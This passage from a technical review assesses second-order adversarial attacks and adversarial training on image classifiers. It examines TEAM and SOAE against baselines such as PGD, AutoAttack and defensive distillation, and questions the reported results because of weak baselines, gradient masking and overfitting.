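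The score, which they call optimality, covers all budgets instead of one. For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against $\epsilon$ and measure the area under the curve. They compare this with the curve for an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. A score of 100% means that the attack matched this best result everywhere. On an undefended CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet with an $\ell_2$ norm, the results varied widely between implementations:

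| Attack | Optimality, worst to best implementation | Backward passes, best implementation |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 93.3% to 98.0% | 1,000 |
| PGD with budget search | 51.4% to 96.1% | 980 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 65.3% to 96.0% | 999 |
| Trust region | 87.6% to 89.1% | 141 |
| DeepFool | 47.9% to 67.2% | 24 to 80 |
| FGSM with budget search | 44.3% to 45.5% | 20 |

The decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack takes gradient steps while shrinking its $\ell_2$ budget after a success and enlarging it after a failure. It does not use the Hessian, and neither does the trust-region attack on a ReLU network like this one.

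In the January 2020 comparison, PGD's perturbations were three times as large as DeepFool's on MNIST and ten times as large on CIFAR-10. With a budget search, the best PGD implementation easily beats DeepFool, although it uses many more gradients. Searching for a small budget can therefore reverse the ranking without any second derivatives. DeepFool is also a weaker baseline than it may seem, so a new minimum-norm attack should be compared with DDN or a well-implemented version of Carlini-Wagner. Qian and colleagues used the CleverHans library for several competing attacks. Its version of Carlini-Wagner scored 95.5% in AttackBench, so poor results from that attack are more likely to be due to its settings than to the method.

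TEAM would be at a disadvantage in a comparison that counted computation fairly. Computing its full Hessian on CIFAR-10 normally takes 3,072 Hessian-vector products, so the attack would reach AttackBench's limit before building its first quadratic model. On MNIST, the 784 products would use most or all of the limit. Some methods need less computation on TEAM's test networks, where all the curvature of a logit comes from at most 256 sigmoid units, but a comparison should count the passes the attack actually uses. None of the three papers reports the number of passes or the running time for the untargeted attacks.

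Comparing mean perturbation sizes also requires that both attacks succeed on the same images, or that the averages include the failures in some way. This is easy on an undefended network, where an attack with no limit on the perturbation should eventually succeed on every image. Cinà and colleagues treat any failure as a sign that something is wrong with how the attack was run. By that standard, DeepFool's 81.4% success rate suggests a faulty baseline.

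No one appears to have independently replicated the TEAM or 2021 comparisons. AttackBench doesn't include TEAM. Qian and colleagues linked to their code in July 2020, so another group could in principle rerun the attack on a documented network and also test the version without a Hessian.

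## Results against defended networks

On an undefended network, most iterative attacks eventually succeed, so using curvature can only make perturbations smaller or the search shorter. On a defended network, a second-order attack could also find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Three sets of experiments appear to show this. TEAM was tested against defensive distillation, while SOAE and the attack of Li and colleagues were tested against adversarial training.

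### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation changes the softmax by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The defender trains one network at a high temperature $T$ and records its confidences on the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those confidences at the same temperature, but runs it at $T = 1$.

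Because training divides the logits by $T$, the second network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with $T = 100$. When the network runs at $T = 1$, logits this large push one confidence to almost exactly 1 and the rest to almost exactly 0.

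Qian and colleagues attacked distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at eleven temperatures from 1 to 100. In the July 2020 version of TEAM, they report that all their attacks succeeded on every image at every temperature, while distillation stopped most attempts by JSMA, FGSM, DeepFool and M-DI²-FGSM. They explain that the last three of these attacks fail at $T = 100$ because every component of the confidences' gradient is zero, and that TEAM's objectives do not depend on this gradient.

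That is true of the three objectives built on logits, but not of the three built on confidences. If distillation increases the difference between a two-class network's logits from 2 to 200, the confidence in the wrong class falls to about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Both the gradient and the Hessian of the correct class's confidence $s$ contain the factor $1-s$, which rounds to zero. The quadratic model of the confidence is therefore as flat as the linear one, so the Hessian doesn't help the attacker.

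Attacking a logit avoids the problem whether or not the attack uses curvature. Multiplying all the logits by 100 also multiplies their gradients and Hessians by 100, which changes neither TEAM's best perturbation within a given budget nor a plain step along the logit's gradient. DeepFool's step is also unchanged if its score is a difference of logits, so it fails here because it is applied to confidences.

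L-BFGS gives the clearest comparison because it estimates curvature whichever score it attacks. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, it fails on distilled networks with its original loss, which depends on the confidences, but no longer fails with an objective based on logits. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the same kind of objective with ordinary gradient descent. Qian and colleagues left it out of their distillation experiment because it had already reached 100% success. The choice of score therefore explains these results, and estimating curvature is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to succeed.

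JSMA already uses logits, so it fails for a different reason. It gives equal weight to equal changes in any two logits, but raising a logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the confidences, while lowering the largest one from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. Larger logits make this error worse. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ again before the softmax, taking the gradient of the resulting confidences and simplifying the rule for choosing pixels. At $T = 100$, distillation had cut the original attack's success rate to 0.45%. The repaired attack reached its chosen target class on 96.4% of images, changing an average of 36.4 pixels. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that even a targeted version of the gradient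 sign method can defeat distillation.

TEAM's budgets in this experiment were also large. An $\ell_2$ length of 3.0 is six times the common budget on CIFAR-10, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255. The $\ell_\infty$ result conflicts with the paper's tables for undefended networks, where TEAM's $\ell_\infty$ perturbations averaged at least 1.32 even for the easiest target class. Either the two experiments used different scales or one set of numbers is wrong.

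### Gradient masking

Distillation is a case of gradient masking: it makes the gradients useless for an attack but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, and an answer to each:

- Operations without useful derivatives, or numerical errors, can make gradients missing or wrong. The attacker runs the network normally but replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth approximation during backpropagation.
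- A defence that changes the image or the network at random gives a different gradient each time. The attacker averages many of them.
- Very deep computations, such as a network applied repeatedly to its own output, can make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the repeated computation.

None of these methods needs a second derivative. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent. They considered the choice of optimiser far less important than using an iterative attack.

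Using the Hessian does little to overcome gradient masking, because the attacker computes it by differentiating the same gradient. If rounding makes the gradient zero throughout a region, the Hessian is zero there too. The exact Hessian can help in the special case where the gradient is zero only at the starting point and the loss surface curves upward around it.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a defence masks its gradients: a one-step attack beats an iterative one; an attack that uses only the network's outputs beats one with full access to the network; an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images; random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none; or allowing a larger perturbation does not raise the success rate. A defence that shows none of these signs may still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist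 Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the list as conclusive, particularly for defences that inject random noise.

Athalye and colleagues concluded that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does not mask gradients. Their attacks left a network trained this way with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But they tested each defence only on the largest dataset for which its developers claimed protection, so this result is weak evidence about the MNIST version, which behaves differently.

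### A different norm on MNIST

Li and colleagues trained MNIST networks to resist perturbations in one norm and attacked them in both, with budgets of 4.0 in $\ell_2$ and 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$. They compared PGD with their own attack, which follows a gradient averaged over random shifts of the image. Their networks included ones trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made against other networks. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

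| Training method and norm | PGD, ℓ2 | Li and colleagues, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ | Li and colleagues, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 91.7% | 3.2% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Ensemble, ℓ∞ | 65.3% | 65.8% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 97.0% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, ℓ2 | 91.7% | 81.7% | 19.7% | 16.9% |

The new attack outperformed PGD most on two networks trained in $\ell_\infty$ but attacked in $\ell_2$. It reduced accuracy to 0.0% on the network trained with PGD and 3.2% on the one trained with TRADES, compared with 92.8% and 91.7% under the PGD attack. When attack and training used the same norm, the new attack was usually only 0.1 to 1.6 points stronger than PGD, but the difference was 10 points on the network trained with TRADES in $\ell_2$.

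The 92.8% accuracy under PGD needs explaining, but the 0.0% accuracy is not very surprising. An $\ell_2$ budget of 4.0 is enough to turn 16 black pixels fully white, while training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 never exposes the network to a change larger than 0.3 in any pixel. On an undefended MNIST network, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed perturbations with an average $\ell_2$ length of only 1.76 to reach a random target class.

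Masking could explain it. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network can remove the effect of changes of up to 0.3 by applying a threshold, such as passing each pixel through $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. A black pixel then has no effect on the output until it rises above 0.5, so its gradient is zero at the start. PGD therefore doesn't change the pixel, although an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.0 would allow it to become white. Random noise can push the pixel past the threshold, where the gradient can be nonzero. The Hessian at the black pixel is also zero, so it would not have helped.

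The new attack had no advantage over $\ell_2$ PGD against the network trained with examples from other networks, which supports this explanation. This method, ensemble adversarial training, makes masking less likely because a network can't weaken those examples by spoiling its own gradients. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that the attack works by exploiting a "degenerate global minimum", a solution in which training has made adversarial examples hard to find instead of removing them.

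Part of the gap may also come from how PGD was run. The paper gives PGD's step as $\alpha$ times the raw gradient, while its own attack divides the averaged gradient by its length. If the code followed that formula, PGD would barely have moved the image when the gradient was short. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 0.001, each step would move the image by only 0.0001. The formula may be shorthand, since the paper also writes FGSM without its sign function. The main text doesn't give the number of PGD steps or random starts, so it is hard to judge how strong the baseline was.

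The budget also mattered. When Li and colleagues halved it to 2.0, their attack reduced accuracy to 41.04%, apparently on a TRADES network. Accuracy under PGD was far higher even at 4.0, so a large budget does not explain the difference between the attacks.

They saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10 and suggest that its images have too many dimensions for training to reach even a degenerate minimum. Croce and Hein's results also differ between the datasets. They compared the Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, with three gradient-based attacks under $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The Square Attack did at least as well as the best of the other three on all nine defended MNIST networks, but on only one of 28 CIFAR-10 networks. An attack with less information should not match or beat the others so consistently, so some masking seems common on defended MNIST networks, and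 less so on CIFAR-10. A threshold would also be a poor defence on CIFAR-10, where intermediate pixel values carry much of the image's information.

On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, however, the Square Attack's advantage was only two points. This is evidence of mild masking within the $\ell_\infty$ budget used in training, but the results of Li and colleagues require severe masking beyond that budget. A random search with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.0 on Li and colleagues' networks would test for severe masking more directly.

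### AutoAttack as a common test

Masking and badly tuned attacks had made many published robustness figures unreliable, so Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without adjustment for each defence. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

| Attack | What it does | Search per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | raises the loss within the budget | 100 steps |
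| Auto-PGD, targeted logit ratio | aims for nine wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest successful perturbation | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | tries random changes without gradients | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. The large early steps explore the allowed region before smaller ones refine the result.

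The second attack uses the difference of logits ratio. In its simpler, untargeted form, this is the margin loss divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 or adding the same number to each leaves the ratio unchanged. Inflating the logits, as distillation does, therefore cannot by itself weaken this attack. Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradients had vanished. Dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective without changing any prediction.

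The four attacks fail on different defences. On the network where it did worst, the targeted ratio attack left accuracy almost 12 percentage points higher than the best of the four did. The corresponding gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for the Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 points. They call AutoAttack a minimal test, so a stronger attack is possible in principle. AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench covers more than 120 defences. The leaderboard lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate from any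 attack.

### SOAE on adversarially trained networks

Qian and colleagues compared SOAE with AutoAttack and 20-step PGD, giving each attack an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They trained the networks themselves, using PGD or TRADES. For ImageNet-100, they selected 100,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset, network and training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | SOAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
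| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, PGD | 80.64% | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, TRADES | 85.61% | 45.38% | 41.34% | 40.26% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, PGD | 81.83% | 43.66% | 42.62% | 39.14% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, TRADES | 86.54% | 45.70% | 43.70% | 41.21% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet18, PGD | 78.26% | 55.37% | 48.66% | 40.31% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet18, TRADES | 82.91% | 56.09% | 47.25% | 40.05% |
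| MNIST, ResNet18, PGD | 86.34% | 55.89% | 49.10% | 30.85% |
| MNIST, ResNet18, TRADES | 85.98% | 53.87% | 40.27% | 38.32% |

SOAE beat AutoAttack on every network in the table, by 1.1 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, 7.2 and 8.4 points on ImageNet-100, and as much as 18 points on MNIST. If these results are right, there are many adversarial examples that none of AutoAttack's four components finds. The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues about first-order adversaries predicts a much smaller gain.

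Margins of this size would be unusual on adversarially trained networks. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein found that the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack each left between 44.28% and 44.75% accuracy. Adding the Square Attack and combining all the results lowered this only to 44.04%. AutoAttack failed to improve on the published figure for only one network in their study. That network had already been tested with a PGD variant that used up to 36,000 steps per image (180 restarts of 200 steps) and lowered accuracy by 0.03 points more than AutoAttack did. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the quasi-Newton solver PyGRANSO finished within 0.6 points of Auto-PGD when both used the margin loss.

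AutoAttack's results look normal beside those of PGD, so a faulty AutoAttack run is an unlikely cause of the gap. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points more than PGD did on CIFAR-10, and by 7 to 9 points more on ImageNet-100. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results were below the published figures by broadly similar amounts, 3 points for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and 5.8 points for a robust ImageNet network. The SOAE figures are therefore harder to explain, especially since SOAE's direction, $H^{-1}g$, is a poor choice for maximising the quadratic model.

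SOAE was not always stronger than AutoAttack. Qian and colleagues acknowledge an exception on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 trained with SOAR, a regulariser based on the quadratic model. SOAE, a single attack that uses more information about curvature, left 35.45% accuracy on this network, while AutoAttack, a diverse set of first-order attacks, left only 19.66%. The one-step attack FGSM was also slightly stronger than PGD, leaving 55.70% accuracy compared with 56.06%, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

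The MNIST results are the least reliable. The PGD-trained ResNet18 classifies only 86.34% of unmodified digits correctly, compared with 98.53% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack even with a budget of 0.3, almost ten times as large as 8/255. An advantage over AutoAttack on such a poorly trained network is weak evidence of an advantage on properly trained ones.

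The result for the undefended MNIST network is also odd. Its reported accuracy falls from 97.78% to 0.07% under a single FGSM step of 8/255, or 0.031. On the undefended network in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, even for the easiest target class, an iterative $\ell_\infty$ attack needed an average change of 0.13 and FGSM needed 0.22, about seven times the step reported here. Networks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the MNIST experiments used a larger budget than the one stated.

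Their version of Li and colleagues' attack gives a further reason for doubt. On the PGD-trained MNIST ResNet18, it lowered accuracy to 20.20%, almost 36 points lower than PGD did, although both the training and the attack used $\ell_\infty$. Li and colleagues found a difference of only 1.2 points in the corresponding test, with a far larger budget. On CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues saw no similar effect, the new version beat PGD by about 2 points and even AutoAttack slightly on both PGD-trained networks.

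Other figures suggest errors in the tables or missing settings. The SOAR-trained ResNet18 has the same accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 87.95% without an attack and 56.06% under PGD, which is very unlikely for two different datasets. In a separate test of SOAE's settings on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Qian and colleagues describe accuracy "below 16%" on a normally trained ResNet18 as good performance, while the main table gives 0.08%. Fewer iterations in the separate test could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't say how many were used.

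They also report that SOAE's perturbations are harder to see than FGSM's, with a PSNR of 79.53 decibels on CIFAR-10 compared with 74.70. But FGSM changes almost every pixel by 8/255, which gives a PSNR of about 30. A value of 74.70 would mean a typical change of about 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is far too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image, so these numbers can't confirm that SOAE stayed within its budget.

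In the 2024 journal version, Qian and colleagues repeat all three accuracy tables unchanged. They add that they had to rewrite the attack of Li and colleagues because its code was not public, which may explain some of the disagreement with the original results. Running SOAE on a few networks from RobustBench would be more informative, because other researchers have already attacked those networks and anyone could verify that each new adversarial example is misclassified and within the budget.

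## Training on second-order adversarial examples

An attack that finds adversarial examples PGD misses might also produce better training data. Qian and colleagues tested this idea with their 2021 attack, which uses a full Hessian, and later with SOAE. They report that networks trained on SOAE examples resist AutoAttack better than networks trained on PGD examples. But their PGD baseline was weak, and other groups have reached higher robust accuracy with well-tuned PGD training.

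### The 2021 procedure

After initialising the weights, Qian and colleagues repeat four steps for each training image in each epoch, or pass through the training set:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ and the Hessian $H$ of the loss at the original image, using the current weights.
2. Build the quadratic model of the loss from them.
3. Repeat $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g + H\delta)$ a total of $n$ times.
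4. Update the weights with one gradient step that lowers the network's true loss at $x+\delta$.

Training uses the quadratic model only to compute the perturbation. The weight update uses the actual loss, evaluated only at the perturbed image, so the network never trains on the original image.

The printed algorithm gives no starting value for $\delta$. If it starts at zero, $n$ steps can change a pixel by at most $n\alpha$, so setting $n\alpha = \epsilon$ would enforce an $\ell_\infty$ budget without a projection. The $\ell_2$ budget in the paper's stated problem would still need a projection. Qian and colleagues say they chose the attack's parameters through many experiments, but they don't list $n$, $\alpha$ or the number of epochs.

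Starting from zero also makes the procedure similar to FGSM. The first step is $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and each pixel keeps moving in the same direction unless the curvature term $H\delta$ outweighs $g$ at that pixel and reverses the sign. If no sign reverses, the Hessian has no effect and the result is an FGSM example with a step of $n\alpha$.

The Hessian also has to be recomputed in every epoch because it changes with the weights. On CIFAR-10, computing a full Hessian for each of the 50,000 training images normally takes about 154 million Hessian-vector products per epoch, while seven-step PGD takes 350,000 gradients. For this dataset, Qian and colleagues used AlexNet, which normally has ReLU units, so ten gradients per image would have given the same Hessian inside each linear piece of the network. They instead derive the Hessian layer by layer with the chain rule, and they report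 no training time.

### The heat map

To test the procedure, they trained LeNet on MNIST and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, using examples from their own attack and five others (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and M-DI²-FGSM). They then measured the accuracy of every trained network under every attack. They conclude that training on an attack protects against that attack, and that second-order training protects against all the first-order attacks and gives higher accuracy than PGD training.

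The heat map is weak evidence for the second conclusion. It covers 200 randomly chosen images that the initial network classified correctly. At 50% accuracy, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way, so a difference of a few points between two networks could easily be chance. Using only images that the initial network got right also removes many of the harder ones, especially on CIFAR-10, where the network was less accurate.

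Qian and colleagues also don't say whether they generated new adversarial examples against each trained network. If they reused examples made against the initial network, the heat map measures only how well those examples transfer, and adversarially trained networks resist transferred examples much more easily than they resist direct attacks. The heat map doesn't include AutoAttack, so a network could do well on it by masking its gradients.

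### Training on SOAE

The later experiments are larger and include AutoAttack. Qian and colleagues trained every network for 300 epochs in batches of 128 images, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0003. The budget was 8/255. Their PGD baseline took seven steps of 2/255 for each training image. The table gives each network's accuracy without an attack, followed by its accuracy under AutoAttack:

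| Dataset and network | PGD training | TRADES | SOAE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 80.64%, 40.59% | 85.61%, 41.34% | 85.47%, 45.98% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 81.83%, 42.62% | 86.54%, 43.70% | 86.38%, 47.53% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet18 | 78.26%, 48.66% | 82.91%, 47.25% | 84.50%, 52.99% |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 86.34%, 49.10% | 85.98%, 40.27% | 87.62%, 39.10% |
| MNIST, Wide ResNet | 84.55%, 44.51% | 80.56%, 42.79% | 85.23%, 45.22% |

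On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, robust accuracy was 4 to 5 points higher with SOAE training than with PGD training, and 3 to 6 points higher than with TRADES. Clean accuracy was also 4 to 6 points higher than with PGD training. On MNIST, Qian and colleagues describe SOAE training as state of the art even under AutoAttack, but on the ResNet18 it was 10 points worse than PGD training. The MNIST networks were poorly trained, so these results are weak evidence for or against SOAE training.

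The size of the gain on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack used to measure it. On the ResNet18, SOAE training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 42.86% to 54.72%, a gain of almost 12 points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the gain was 5.4 points, less than half as large.

SOAE was weaker than AutoAttack against the CIFAR-10 networks trained on SOAE examples, leaving 49.27% accuracy on the ResNet18 and 51.46% on the Wide ResNet. It was stronger than AutoAttack against the networks trained with PGD and TRADES. This suggests that SOAE training protected the networks against SOAE in particular, as well as making them more robust in general. On ImageNet-100, SOAE remained stronger than AutoAttack, reducing accuracy to 47.90% on the SOAE-trained network and 40.31% on the PGD-trained one.

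SOAE training takes much more computation than PGD training. At the recommended thresholds, one SOAE iteration on CIFAR-10 requires 10 to 17 times as many gradient computations as the whole seven-step PGD attack. Qian and colleagues don't report how many iterations they used in training or how long training took. A fair test would give PGD training the same amount of computation, for example by using more steps or a larger network.

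### Comparison with well-tuned PGD training

The ResNet18 baseline of 40.59% is low for PGD training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports 48.51% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD at the same budget. This is 8 points above the baseline of Qian and colleagues and 2.5 points above their SOAE-trained network. It is also a point above their SOAE-trained Wide ResNet, although a Wide ResNet is usually the stronger architecture.

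Part of the difference may come from overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that long adversarial training makes networks less robust on new images, even as their loss on adversarial training images continues to fall. During 200 epochs of PGD training on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet reached 56.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training. In the paper's reproduction of TRADES, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

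The remedy was to keep the weights from the best epoch, which Rice and colleagues chose using 1,000 held-out training images instead of the test set. A ResNet-18 selected this way had 53.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 53.3% when they chose the epoch on the test set. They concluded that PGD training with early stopping could match nearly all the recent improvements on it, including TRADES.

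Qian and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and don't mention selecting the best epoch or lowering the learning rate. If they used the final weights, their PGD and TRADES networks had probably overfitted. SOAE training may have overfitted less, which would be an advantage in a 300-epoch run but would not show that better inner maximisation helps. Reporting both the best and the final epoch for each method would separate the effect of reduced overfitting from that of better inner maximisation.

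Weight decay has an effect of similar size. On a Wide ResNet with 34 layers, Pang and colleagues changed only this setting and measured the following accuracies after PGD training:

| Weight decay | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

The smallest and largest values differ by 5.8 points, more than SOAE training gained over PGD training on either CIFAR-10 network. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at that would not notice the problem. Changing the optimiser from SGD to Adam lowered a ResNet-18's robust accuracy by another 4.5 points.

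Baselines in later papers are similarly uneven. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 46.26% under AutoAttack for PGD training on the same kind of Wide ResNet, 6 points below the best result of Pang and colleagues. *CIFS* (2021) reports 44.00% for a PGD-trained ResNet-18. A new training method can look several points better than PGD training if the baseline comes from the lower end of this range.

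The 5-point gain in Qian and colleagues' table may not hold once each method is tuned. They used the same number of epochs, batch size and weight decay for every method, but the same settings can harm one method more than another. Better settings might have improved SOAE training too, though nobody appears to have tested this. In the published results, SOAE training as they ran it gives less robust accuracy than ordinary PGD training can achieve.

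It also gives lower accuracy under attack than newer first-order methods on small networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack for adversarial weight perturbation, which briefly perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. It reports 49.40% for SOVR, which changes the loss function. Both methods were tested on a ResNet-18 variant, with clean accuracies of 81.11% and 81.90% respectively.

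### Stronger and weaker inner attacks

Both second-order training methods assume that a stronger inner attack produces a more robust network. Training lowers the loss only at the perturbations that the attack finds, so the network can remain vulnerable if another perturbation within the budget produces a much higher loss. Catastrophic overfitting is the extreme case, and *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that it can happen suddenly.

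A stronger attack adds little to training when PGD already finds close to the maximum loss. The repeated PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at maxima with nearly the same loss, which suggests that PGD leaves only a small gap. On the tuned ResNet-18 of Pang and colleagues, accuracy was 53.58% under ten-step PGD and 48.51% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed adversarial examples for about 5% of the test images. This difference roughly indicates how much room is left for improvement, though a perfect attack during training might find more adversarial examples on the training images.

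Experiments that vary the number of PGD steps support the premise when the weaker attack uses very few steps. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024), a ResNet-18 variant trained with two-step PGD had 42.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smallest perturbation budget tested. Training with ten steps raised this to 46.95%. At the largest budget, where a short attack is less adequate, training with longer attacks raised accuracy from 3.77% to 11.48%.

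With a small $\ell_2$ budget, training on single-step attacks can give almost as much robustness as training on multi-step attacks. Rice and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of about 0.5 and tested each network's best epoch against $\ell_2$ PGD. Training with FGSM gave 70.8% accuracy, and training with ten-step PGD gave 71.6%.

Wang and colleagues argued in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) that strong attacks can be harmful early in training. They proposed starting with weaker examples and letting the attack come closer to convergence as training goes on. A simpler way to start with weak attacks is to increase the budget gradually. Pang and colleagues did this over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, and it made almost no difference. Accuracy under AutoAttack was between 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% when they used the full budget from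 the start. Wang and colleagues' rule could still help, because it adjusts how thoroughly the attack searches instead of how far it may move.

Friendly adversarial training, proposed in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), also weakens the attack. It ends PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image, instead of continuing to raise the loss. The reasoning is that strong attacks can push examples deep into the region of another class, which makes the classes harder to separate. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to cause a misclassification, so the training examples grow stronger without a fixed schedule. The paper claims better clean accuracy, competitive robust accuracy and fewer gradient computations.

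The clean accuracy does improve, but AutoAttack reveals a cost. Pang and colleagues tested this rule with three schedules, which allowed the attack extra steps after the first error as training went on. All three lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 3 points. The table compares one of them with SOAE training:

| Training of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
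| PGD, full attack (Pang and colleagues) | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| PGD, attack ended early (Pang and colleagues) | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| SOAE (Qian and colleagues) | 85.47% | 54.72% | 45.98% |

Ending the attack early gave nearly the same clean and robust accuracy as SOAE training, with far fewer gradients. This casts doubt on the premise that SOAE training helps because SOAE is a stronger inner attack. SOAE training also gave higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than tuned PGD training, as one would expect if its inner attack were weaker. The match with early stopping could be a coincidence, since the training settings differed and SOAE was stronger than PGD when Qian and colleagues used it to test this network. They may have used a weaker version of SOAE in training, perhaps with fewer iterations.

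A larger Wide ResNet shows a similar trade-off. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* lists friendly training at 89.34% clean accuracy and 43.05% under AutoAttack, compared with 86.06% and 46.26% for PGD training. The friendly training figures come from another paper, so the settings may not match exactly.

The SOAE tables also show that a stronger attack can be worse for training. Qian and colleagues include a method they describe as training with Li and colleagues' attack. That attack was slightly stronger than PGD against their PGD-trained ResNet18, but the ResNet18 trained with it had only 38.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.6 points less than the PGD-trained one. On the Wide ResNet, the difference was 3.7 points. This may be because the attack's examples are less varied or because the network learns to mask its gradients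 against it.

Once the inner attack is reasonably strong, overfitting seems to be a bigger obstacle. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images falls late in training even though the attack remains effective on the training images. Running a stronger attack on the training set can reveal catastrophic overfitting but not this kind, because the network really has become more robust on the images it trains on. Of the remedies they tried, only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier raised the best accuracy under PGD from 53.3% to 59.8%.

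### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The current record also came from data and computation. On RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 network for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) trained this network, a 94-layer Wide ResNet, with 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

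Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robust accuracy from the resources used in training and account for the quality of images from different generative models. They used these laws to decide how to allocate computation, which let them match the previous record with 20% less computation, or beat it by about 1 point with a network a third of the size. With more computation, they beat it by about 3 points. They credit these gains to better use of data and computation, not to a stronger inner attack.

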